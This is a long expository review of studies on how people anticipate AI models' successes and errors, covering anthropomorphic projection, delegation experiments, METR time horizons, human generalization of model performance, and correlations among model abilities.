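They tested a milder version of this prediction in August 2024. The problems came from two pools, marked by blue or green borders. People solved 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a problem, gave it to either a random person or the AI, and learned whether it was solved, earning a few cents if it was. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each pool. The best choice was to give the AI only the green ones.

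Half of the participants saw the AI presented as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and instructions that described it in the active voice. The other half saw the same AI presented as a "black box", described in the passive voice with no human references. If a humanlike appearance encourages projection, more people should delegate everything to Morgan than to the black box.

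Thirty-four percent of participants gave Morgan both pools, compared with 15 percent for the black box. Fifty-five percent made the best choice with Morgan, compared with 73 percent with the black box. The black-box presentation also lowered people's general opinion of the AI, which could produce the same result without any change in projection, but most of the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux controlled for initial opinions. Participants' beliefs about the two pools also support Dreyfuss and Raux's account. Those who thought Morgan was good at one pool tended to think it was good at the other, but the two beliefs about the black box were unrelated by the end.

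These figures come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample, of 309, fewer people again handed everything to the black box, as Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted before collecting the data, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which pool was harder for people, so the researchers labelled the pools "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. That is a reasonable fix, but the evidence for better choices comes only from the smaller sample.

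More than half of the participants with Morgan still found the arrangement that complete projection rules out, so most of them can't have been projecting completely after 60 rounds. Giving the AI every problem was also only a small mistake. On average, it would yield 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for giving the AI nothing. Someone who wasn't sure how the AI compared with people on the blue problems therefore had little to lose by giving it those problems.

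### Unreasonable mistakes

People can tell a reasonable misunderstanding from a bizarre one even when the question has no obvious difficulty level, as with questions about parenting. Dreyfuss and Raux used this distinction in a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to one in a store of prepared questions and shows an answer that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give good advice about something the user didn't ask.

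The researchers searched real conversations for pairs in which users asked the same question in different words and received equally useless answers, one much stranger than the other. In one pair, users asked which brand of car seat to buy. One answer explained where in the car to install the seat, and the other discussed brands of baby food. To measure how reasonable each mistake was, the researchers asked parents to estimate the chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question that way. Other parents rated how useful the answers were.

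The main experiment had 905 participants, nearly all of them current or expecting parents. Everyone read the same three useful answers from a chatbot called Dewey and then two useless ones, either the more reasonable or the less reasonable of each pair. Confidence in Dewey fell in both groups after the useless answers, but it fell 80 percent more in the group that saw the less reasonable ones, and trust fell 75 percent more. Participants could then choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Dewey was the choice of 39 percent of the group that saw the less reasonable answers and 49 percent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 percent of the second (about 15) used Dewey. Because these numbers are so small, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in trust.

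Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different average estimates of its accuracy can't both have been right. Parents rated Dewey's answers as mostly useful. Its worst mistakes, such as confusing car seats with baby food, came from measuring the similarity of texts in a way that people don't. A human adviser would probably make such a mistake only if they were very bad at the job or unwell.

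Other research suggests that people judge a machine's mistakes partly by how understandable they seem to a human. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which people distrusted detection systems that failed on images that seemed easy. Müller's own participants rated a simulated AI meant to highlight people near railway tracks. Some of its misses were understandable, such as a small or half-hidden figure, while others involved people in plain sight. This difference affected the ratings, but the position of the people had the strongest effect, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not take danger into account. Participants evidently held the system to the standards of a train driver.

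### When easy errors did not matter more

In a preregistered experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find the effect that this research would suggest. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, which ranged from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a complication such as a fork. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

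Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, and each success earned them 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Because people paid the random price and not their bid, they had no reason to bid less than they thought using the tool was worth. Someone who expected the tool to succeed 60 percent of the time, and didn't mind risk, should have bid 30 cents.

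More errors led to lower bids, as expected. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen errors on easy diagrams bid only slightly less (23 cents) than people who had seen errors on hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

One possible reason Dreyfuss and Raux found an effect and Anthis and colleagues did not is that the bids in the later study were not a very sensitive measure. The tool's visible success rate was 90 percent in the one-error groups and 50 percent in the five-error groups, yet bids fell by only 6 cents, or 12 percentage points of expected success. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, or 10 percentage points. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure did only about 5 points more damage than a hard one, so the later study could well have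 missed an effect of that size. Going by the rounded figures, its results are compatible with easy errors having lowered bids by about 3 cents more than hard ones, which is as much as two additional errors lowered them.

The design may have mattered more than the sample size. Each participant in the mathematics experiment learned one result before revising a prediction. In the diagram experiment, everyone saw the same ten tasks, so people who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. Those successes could have offset the failures when people judged the tool's ability.

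In the simplest standard model of test performance, the Rasch model, they cancel exactly. It makes the log-odds of a right answer equal to ability minus difficulty:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

Suppose that able agents pass an easy task 27 times in 28 and a hard task 3 times in 4, while weak agents pass the easy task 3 times in 4 and the hard task 1 time in 4. These rates fit the Rasch model. A judge who starts with even odds that an agent is able or weak would update on the results as follows.

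| What the judge sees | Chance that the agent is able |
|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 12.5% |
| Fails the hard task | 25% |
| Fails the easy task, passes the hard one | 30% |
| Passes the easy task, fails the hard one | 30% |

Difficulty matters a great deal after one result, but after both, only the number of successes matters. A person could therefore project human difficulty onto the model completely and still bid the same amount after three easy errors as after three hard ones. Anthis and colleagues expected a difference for another reason, that a tool with a strange pattern of errors would seem less predictable and make cautious people bid less. Their null result counts against that explanation, but it is weaker evidence against projection. A better test would show some people only easy tasks and others only hard ones.

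The tasks also differed less in difficulty. Among the mathematics problems that ChatGPT failed in the experiment, people failed about 9 percent of the easy ones and 77 percent of the hard ones. Anthis and colleagues defined difficulty by how complex the diagram was. Most adults could probably draw a diagram of seven boxes with a fork with a little more time, so failing to do it isn't so different from failing to draw three boxes in a row.

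Anthis and colleagues emphasise how clear the error pattern was. A tool that fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones is odd, but anyone can see what it is bad at. They compare it to a calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at everything else, yet people rely on it without hesitation. On this view, people don't need a tool to have a humanlike order of difficulty, as long as they can learn the order it has. The black box result in the delegation experiment is consistent with this, since most people learned when to use the AI.

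The diagram experiment also showed signs of projection. Participants answered questions before and after it about how much AI helped them, such as whether it made them more productive, and those who had seen easy errors became less positive than those who had seen hard ones. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, five easy errors led to clearly lower bids than five hard errors. That comparison was exploratory, and the pattern did not appear among people who followed AI more closely. But this difference between the groups would make sense if people rely on projection when they know little, as the formula for λ implies. People who have often read that chatbots fail at odd things may no longer be surprised when they do.

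### Whether models share the human order of difficulty

Researchers noticed long before chatbots that machines struggle with things any child can do, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. Dreyfuss and Raux quote Steven Pinker's version, that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". Their newer example is ChatGPT, which passed an MBA course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Such anecdotes show only that there are exceptions. Whether people can reliably project human difficulty onto models depends on how similarly many tasks rank in difficulty for humans and for models.

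Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated how hard questions are for models, using published results on six benchmarks, each with answers from more than 4,000 models. They fitted the Rasch model with language models in place of students. The accuracy of newer models, whose answers were not used in the estimates, fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. So questions seem to have the same order of difficulty for different models.

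The order of difficulty for models had little to do with the usual signs of difficulty for people. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on grade-school word problems, but at -0.08 on a benchmark of harder mathematics. On a set of science questions, school grade and experts' ratings correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. On a broad set of mostly academic questions, the human measures were either unrelated or negatively related to difficulty for models.

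Kordi and colleagues conclude that models and people find different things hard, but they did not measure human difficulty by how many people fail. A seventh-grade question, for example, isn't necessarily harder for seventh-graders than a fifth-grade question is for fifth-graders. The human measures also did not consistently agree with one another, so some of them must be poor guides to what people find hard.

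Studies with better measures find a moderate match. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) compares the probability that models assigned to the right answer with the share of real test-takers who chose it. On the set of reading questions with the closest match, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across models. Other sets did worse, and in some cases models were more confident in the right answer when people found the question harder. For competition mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of -0.52 between people's ratings of a problem's difficulty and models' average accuracy. (The sign is negative because accuracy falls as difficulty rises.)

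By the formula used earlier for pairs of people, a correlation of about 0.5 means that someone who knows which of two problems people find harder can pick the one models find harder about two times in three. That is clearly better than guessing, but less accurate than the same knowledge would be for predicting people. The correlation is also compatible with a model like ChatGPT 3.5 showing no relation between what it and people find hard on one set of questions.

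Models have trouble with the reverse task of judging what is hard for people. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested how well models could sort questions from a large reading and writing test by difficulty. GPT-4.1 did best, with an agreement score of 0.578, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than test-takers found them. This resembles people's projection onto models, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

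### Human time and success at software tasks

The best evidence that human difficulty does predict what models can do comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures difficulty by the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of each model's success rate against human time:

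log-odds of success = slope × (log of time horizon − log of human time)

This is close to the Rasch model, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty. The time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50 percent. It describes the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

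METR's time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This is broadly true of METR's tasks, and models' horizons have grown quickly. The estimated growth rate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added tasks that take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

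The time a task takes people might predict model success well partly because longer tasks have more steps at which something can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from an error, it completes ten steps in a row 90 percent of the time but a hundred only 37 percent of the time. This applies to both people and models, even if they find different steps hard. METR's tasks also range from a few minutes or less to many hours, which makes a relation between time and success easier to see. Questions on a school test all take a few minutes at most, so human time varies too little to predict as much.

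Within a narrower range, human time is a much weaker guide to what models find hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a professional takes. It did rise fairly steadily for most task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

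Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ widely in difficulty for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured everything that made a task hard, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on each of these tasks. A user who knows only how long a task takes people can predict a model's average success rate well but has little idea whether it will succeed on a particular task.

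How long a task takes people isn't easy to measure either. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR's averages leave out the people who failed, so a task that most professionals fail but a few solve quickly will look easier than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

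METR's tasks mostly involve software, and they have clear instructions and a way to check the result. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so a task that takes a programmer an hour and one that takes an editor an hour may differ greatly in difficulty for a model. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff thought none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

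Ordinary work also depends on knowledge that the instructions leave out. METR compares the people whose completion times it uses to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than an experienced employee to do the same job. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of models. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the tasks and methods differ, but a manager who hears that a model can do a day's work and pictures an experienced colleague's day will probably expect far too much.

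## What do people infer from one right or wrong answer?

A manager who has seen a model do one job well still has to decide what else to give it. Nobody can test a model on everything before using it, so people usually generalise from related work, as they would with a new employee.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the rule behind such guesses, which they named the human generalization function. By this rule, a person who has seen one answer revises beliefs about how the same agent would answer another question. They write the revised belief as b(x | x′, f), where f is the model, x′ is the question that the person has seen it answer, and x is the question still to come. Subtracting the earlier belief gives the effect of seeing the answer:

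change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question correctly may expect it to do elementary mathematics but infer nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. People can consistently make the same inferences and still predict wrongly if the model's abilities aren't related in the way they expect.

### A survey across 79 tasks

In the survey, participants on Prolific estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Each participant judged 15 pairs of questions. The 16,347 questions came from 57 tasks in MMLU and 22 in BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks chosen to be difficult for models.

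Most randomly chosen pairs did not change participants' estimates. That makes sense if participants were thinking of people, because two random questions usually come from different subjects, and knowledge of one subject is only weak evidence about another. But it made the survey inefficient, so Vafa and colleagues ran it in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they drew most of the next stage's pairs from the tenth it rated most likely to do so. The final collection has 18,972 examples, and belief changes are much more common in it than they would be in a random sample.

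They then tested how predictable the changes were on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. The fully trained BERT reached an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the discrimination score from the experiments on fluent explanations, with 0.5 as chance.) A rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether both questions came from the same task scored 0.69. So people generalise in a fairly regular way that depends on what the questions are about.

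The 0.81 figure probably overstates BERT's performance a little. Two-thirds of the test pairs came from the 1 percent that an earlier round of predictions had rated most likely to change beliefs, and the rest came from the 1 percent rated least likely. This left out the middling pairs, which are the hardest to predict. GPT-4 scored only 0.64 on the same task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may have lost some of the information needed, but GPT-4 had seen only ten examples, while BERT had trained on more than 18,000.

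Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a change was 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one, and the survey responses had the same pattern. A careful reasoner would also react more to wrong answers, so the pattern need not reflect a bias against machines. Suppose someone thinks a model gets 80 percent of questions right. If a right answer raises that belief by 2 points, a wrong one has to lower it by 8, because otherwise the person could tell in advance which way the belief would move on average. The smaller change is easier to ignore.

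Some participants explained their reasoning. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another assumed the model had a database of questions already answered. A few evidently reasoned from a theory of how the model works, which people rarely need when they judge a colleague.

### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues give an example of how a user's bad generalisation can cancel out an improvement in a model. One model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The first model's user works out its limits, but the second model's user assumes that a model that can do multivariable calculus can do the rest of mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

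| Model | Used for | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | Arithmetic | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Arithmetic and multivariable calculus | All three | 200 | 100 | 67% |

The second model answers every question that the first one can, but it is less accurate in use. Its user gets 100 more right answers and 100 more wrong ones, and is worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, as it easily could in medicine or engineering.

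Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for almost any pair of models where one can do everything the other can. In the proof, a user asks the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it passes. The proof doesn't show how often real users choose questions this way, so they then measured how well people's beliefs matched the answers of eight real models.

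Their measure gives credit for confidence in right answers and for doubt about wrong ones. If b is the user's belief that the model will be right, then

- a right answer scores b
- a wrong answer scores α × (1 − b)

The average score is then divided by the highest possible score, so a user who foresaw every result would score 1. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. Someone who gains one point from a right answer and loses α points from a wrong one should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). This deployment threshold is 50 percent when α is 1 and 99 percent when α is 99.

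| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when mistakes and successes counted equally. At the strictest threshold it ranked last, and Alpaca, the weakest model, ranked first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident, so that people use them on tasks where the models fail.

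The evidence for the reversal is weak. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99 percent is 0.013, from 500 sampled pairs of questions. Under a second scoring rule in the paper, GPT-4 still led at 95 percent and came last only at 99. The beliefs were also simulated, and nobody in the survey judged GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. BERT predicted whether an answer would change a user's mind, and the simulated belief then moved towards the average that real participants had reported after right or wrong answers.

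A simulation like this can produce a reversal even if a model's mistakes follow no strange pattern. In a hypothetical case, users are 70 percent confident after seeing a right answer and 50 percent confident after a wrong one, whatever the questions. One model is right 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent, with mistakes occurring at random. Users of the better model see more right answers, so their average confidence is 66 percent, compared with 58 percent for users of the weaker model. At the 50 percent threshold, the better model scores 0.60 and the weaker one 0.48. At the 99 percent threshold, the better model scores lower, at 0.35 compared with 0.42.

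The flip happens because the strictest score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt the wrong answers, and not at all on how many there are. If a model's first answer impresses users, they will also be more confident in its mistakes. On this basis, the real scores imply that simulated users had roughly 62 percent confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers and 61 percent in Alpaca's, though GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers. The table is good evidence that one answer can't justify 99 percent confidence in the next, but it does little to show that people would be safer with Alpaca.

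People's expectations sometimes failed to match a model's performance. In one case, participants who saw a correct answer about the marginal propensity to consume became more confident of a correct answer to a sum with a few small whole numbers. Llama-2 70B got the economics question right and the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a football team, then failed a nearly identical question about the same team. Vafa and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failure, so the cases don't show how common it was. The leading models of late 2026 get such sums right, and researchers do not seem to have repeated the survey with them.

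### Are people easier to predict than models?

If people's habits of generalising come from experience with one another, they should work better on people than on models. Survey participants did quite well at predicting a person's answers and much worse at predicting a model's, according to MIT's news release about the survey, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024). He, Shorrer and Xia summarise the result the same way in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2026).

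In the published study by Vafa and colleagues, the main survey asked only about language models. The comparison with people is in an appendix and covers two of the 79 tasks, high school chemistry and a kind of logic puzzle about the order of three objects. Fifteen people supplied 300 answers, and the analysis used 585 pairs of questions. Participants knew that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which. When they were confident that the next answer would be right, or confident that it would be wrong, their prediction was correct more often if a person had given the answer. Vafa and colleagues plotted these accuracies without giving the numbers, and limited their conclusion to this set of questions, models and people.

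Hiding the source was a good idea because it forced participants to treat both kinds of answer alike, so the difference in success must come from the answers and not from attitudes to machines. But it also means the experiment can't show how well people predict something they know to be a model, and every chatbot user knows this. With fifteen people, a few who were unusually good or bad at chemistry could also have made the human answers easier to predict.

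### Right answers that don't carry over

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a separate reason to expect a right answer to be less informative when it comes from a model. A short exam can test whether a student understands a concept, although it covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions. They think this works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will write every haiku wrongly and also define the form wrongly, so an examiner who hears the right definition can rule that mistake out.

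Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that sorts every possible example or definition into valid and invalid. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only with the correct interpretation. If a model misinterprets the concept in a way no human would, it can pass the keystone and still be wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

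Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology correctly 94.2 percent of the time, but they often failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly. Their failure rate was 0.40 both when they had to produce an example under some constraint and when they had to edit one. It was 0.55 when they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, but on a scale where guessing counts as 1, so they got about 27 answers in 100 wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

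The argument assumes that people are more consistent than this, which teachers may doubt. Plenty of students can define a sunk cost but still finish a bad film because they paid for the ticket. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of everyday reasoning, found similar gaps in people and models. In one example, Ali has just turned on a stove. Both people and models answer correctly that soup on the stove gets warmer, but both do worse when the soup is on the table instead and they have to say that it gets colder. One right answer is therefore an imperfect guide to people as well, and the question is how much worse a guide it is to models.

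The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old now, but tests from 2026 still show gaps in performance between related questions. The size of the gap varies widely from test to test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares recognising what a character in a story knows with using that knowledge to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4 percent of the time but applied it correctly 27.5 percent of the time. On another, the gaps ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better at the harder-sounding task.

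*DialToM* (2026) found that all 14 models tested were better at interpreting a conversation than at forecasting its course. The gap was unusually small in Gemini 3 Pro, one of the stronger models. A user who has seen a chatbot explain something correctly can't assume it will apply the explanation, though the assumption is safer with some models than others.

### One impression for every subject

People seem to expect an AI to perform more uniformly than a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. The sets covered art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. Two-thirds of them then learned both true scores.

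The researchers made the human and AI partners equally good by taking real people's scores from a pilot study and picking language models that matched them, subject by subject. Even so, participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback shrank this difference, but after 16 sets participants still rated the better AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally good people.

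Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, to see how people connected the subjects. They used the scores that participants predicted to estimate how able participants thought the partner was, rather than the partner's real ability.

Whether the partner was a person or an AI, a version with a separate ability for each subject fitted the predictions better than a version with a single ability. So participants did notice that an AI was better at some subjects than others. But the abilities they attributed to an AI were much more strongly correlated across subjects than those they attributed to a person, even among participants who had seen the true scores. The true correlations were similar for people and AIs.

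Participants with weaker AI partners at first expected them to score about the same in art history, video games and cities. When the early results came in below expectations, participants lowered their estimates by similar amounts in all four subjects, including mathematics. They had already been underestimating the AI at mathematics and video games, so lowering those estimates made them less accurate. After four rounds, their estimates were still close to the partner's overall average.

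The study used different language models for different subjects to match the scores in each, so no real system had the profile participants saw. The study is sound evidence that people expect more uniformity from an AI than from a person with the same record. It can't show that they are wrong to expect this of real models, whose abilities may or may not be correlated across subjects.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed beliefs from one task to the next. Their AI was a script, so the results don't date as models improve. It was right 30 percent of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60 percent at planning a day's travel and 90 percent at answering questions about pictures. The 240 participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and learned the correct answer after every round. Those who finished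 one task with 10 points more confidence in the AI began the next with about 3 points more. (A simpler analysis gave about 4, but part of that is probably due to some people being more optimistic than others throughout.)

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict. Participants thought they were dealing with one system, and a system's failure on most grammar questions is some reason to doubt its travel plans. How much carry-over is reasonable depends on how closely related the abilities of such systems are.

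Within a task, people changed their beliefs too little. The team compared each change with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence:

change = (result − belief) / (strength of the starting belief + answers seen so far)

The result is 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the strength is the number of earlier answers the starting belief counts as. The researchers inferred the strength by asking participants beforehand what they would think if the next answer were right or wrong. Under the formula, someone who starts at 60 percent with a strength of 4 should go up 8 points after a right answer and down 12 after a wrong one. Participants moved about half as far, which in this example would be 4 and 6 points.

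These figures may explain an apparent conflict. Vafa and colleagues found that one answer rarely changes what people expect on an unrelated question, while Kelly and colleagues found that people treat an AI's abilities as closely linked. If one right answer adds 4 points within a task and 30% of that carries over to another, the second estimate rises by about 1 point. Few people would report such a small change in a survey, but the effect could be substantial after dozens of answers. The calculation is rough because it combines an invented starting belief with a carry-over rate measured after ten answers.

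### Predicting a model's choices

A question about how to divide money has no right answer, so someone predicting a model's answer can't rely on a general impression of how often the model is right. In January 2025, He and colleagues studied predictions of this kind. They had 300 Americans make nine economic decisions about risk, waiting for money, sharing it, and playing games with other people. Participants then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot acting for a human user in the same situations, and received a small payment for accuracy. They didn't know the chatbot was GPT-4o.

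| Decision | People's average choice | Prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet on a 35% chance of tripling them, out of 100 | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

The predictions were close to what people did themselves and far from what GPT-4o did. He and colleagues call this anthropomorphic projection, and measure it by comparing two distances:

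relative accuracy = distance from people's choice / (distance from people's choice + distance from GPT-4o's choice)

A score of 0 means that the average prediction equalled the average human choice, and 1 means that it equalled GPT-4o's. For giving tokens away, the unrounded distances are 4.4 and 17.3, which gives 0.20, the highest of the nine scores. The lowest was 0.08. The measure ignores direction, so the bet scores 0.15 even though participants expected the chatbot to be bolder than people and it was actually much more cautious.

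Participants also projected their own tastes onto the chatbot. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 3.5 more, and the other decisions showed the same tendency to varying degrees. When He and colleagues added a new problem, sharing 200 tokens, people's earlier generosity with 100 tokens explained 18 percent of the variation in their predictions, while their willingness to gamble explained less than 4 percent. They seem to have imagined a chatbot as generous as they were and worked out what it would do, rather than just repeating remembered answers.

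Any one of these guesses may be reasonable, just as it can be reasonable for someone who knows little about a model to assume that it finds the same things hard as people do. But GPT-4o's average choice was the same whoever was predicting it, so generous and selfish participants couldn't both be right. Kelly and colleagues found less projection with trivia, where participants' own scores affected their estimates for a person more than for an AI. People who fail a trivia question can still suppose that a machine knows the answer, but on a question of taste they may have only their own preference to guide them.

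In September 2025, He and colleagues asked 300 new participants to predict other people's choices instead of GPT-4o's. These participants projected their own tastes onto others slightly more than the first group had onto the chatbot, but their average predictions were far more accurate. They overestimated how much other people would give by 4 tokens, while the first group had underestimated how much GPT-4o would give by 17. In the prisoner's dilemma, the new group's error was 1 percentage point and the first group's was 41.

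That is much clearer evidence than the fifteen test-takers provide that people predict other people better than they predict models. But it doesn't show that people have much insight into others, because the average guess would equal the average choice if everyone simply guessed that others would choose as they did. Projection succeeds here because the predictors resemble the people they are predicting, and it fails with GPT-4o because GPT-4o doesn't resemble the predictors.

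He and colleagues show in a theoretical model how this mistake could make an improved chatbot harmful, much as in the calculus example. Suppose a chatbot's bias is the distance between its choices and the ones the user would want, and the user sees only a fifth of it. The loss from a bad choice is the square of that distance, and the user can instead take a default choice with an average loss of 1. With a bias of 6, the user perceives 1.2, expects a loss of 1.44, and sensibly takes the default. If developers reduce the bias to 4, the user perceives 0.8 and expects a loss of only 0.64. Unless studying the problem in person would mean an even smaller loss, the user now lets the chatbot decide and incurs a loss of 16.

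GPT-4o had to choose without reasoning first, and newer models may well choose differently. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their personal tastes onto newer models, because people with different tastes will still be making predictions about the same model. Ashesh Rambachan, a co-author of the survey, suggested in MIT's news release that people may get better at predicting models by using them more. In this experiment, people who used AI at least two days a week were no more accurate than the rest. But ordinary use may offer little practice, since few people ask a chatbot to split money with a stranger, and even fewer see how it answers other people.

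## Do a model's abilities go together as a person's do?

Someone who trusts a chatbot with a spreadsheet because it explained a contract well is assuming that abilities go together. This is modestly true of people. Scores on the tests that Driebe and colleagues gave to 88 men had an average correlation of about 0.28. Kelly and colleagues found that people expect abilities to go together even more in an AI than in a person, but this doesn't establish whether the abilities of real models do.

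Researchers have since looked for a general factor in models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They found one, and it is stronger than the general factor in people. This helps users judge which of two models is better, but it is much less helpful for judging whether a model that passes a law exam can also do what any lawyer can.

### The general factor across models

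Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the models tested on them. The median rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. By the formula used earlier for pairs of people, someone who knows which of two models does better on one benchmark can name the better one on another about 76 percent of the time. The figure was 59 percent for two of the men and two of their tests.

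Other collections of scores show a similar pattern. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Each benchmark correlated with that factor at more than 0.76.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports the highest figure. Across the 19 models that had scores on all five of his benchmarks (MMLU, grade-school word problems, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions), the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance. He gives 40 to 60 percent as typical of human test batteries.

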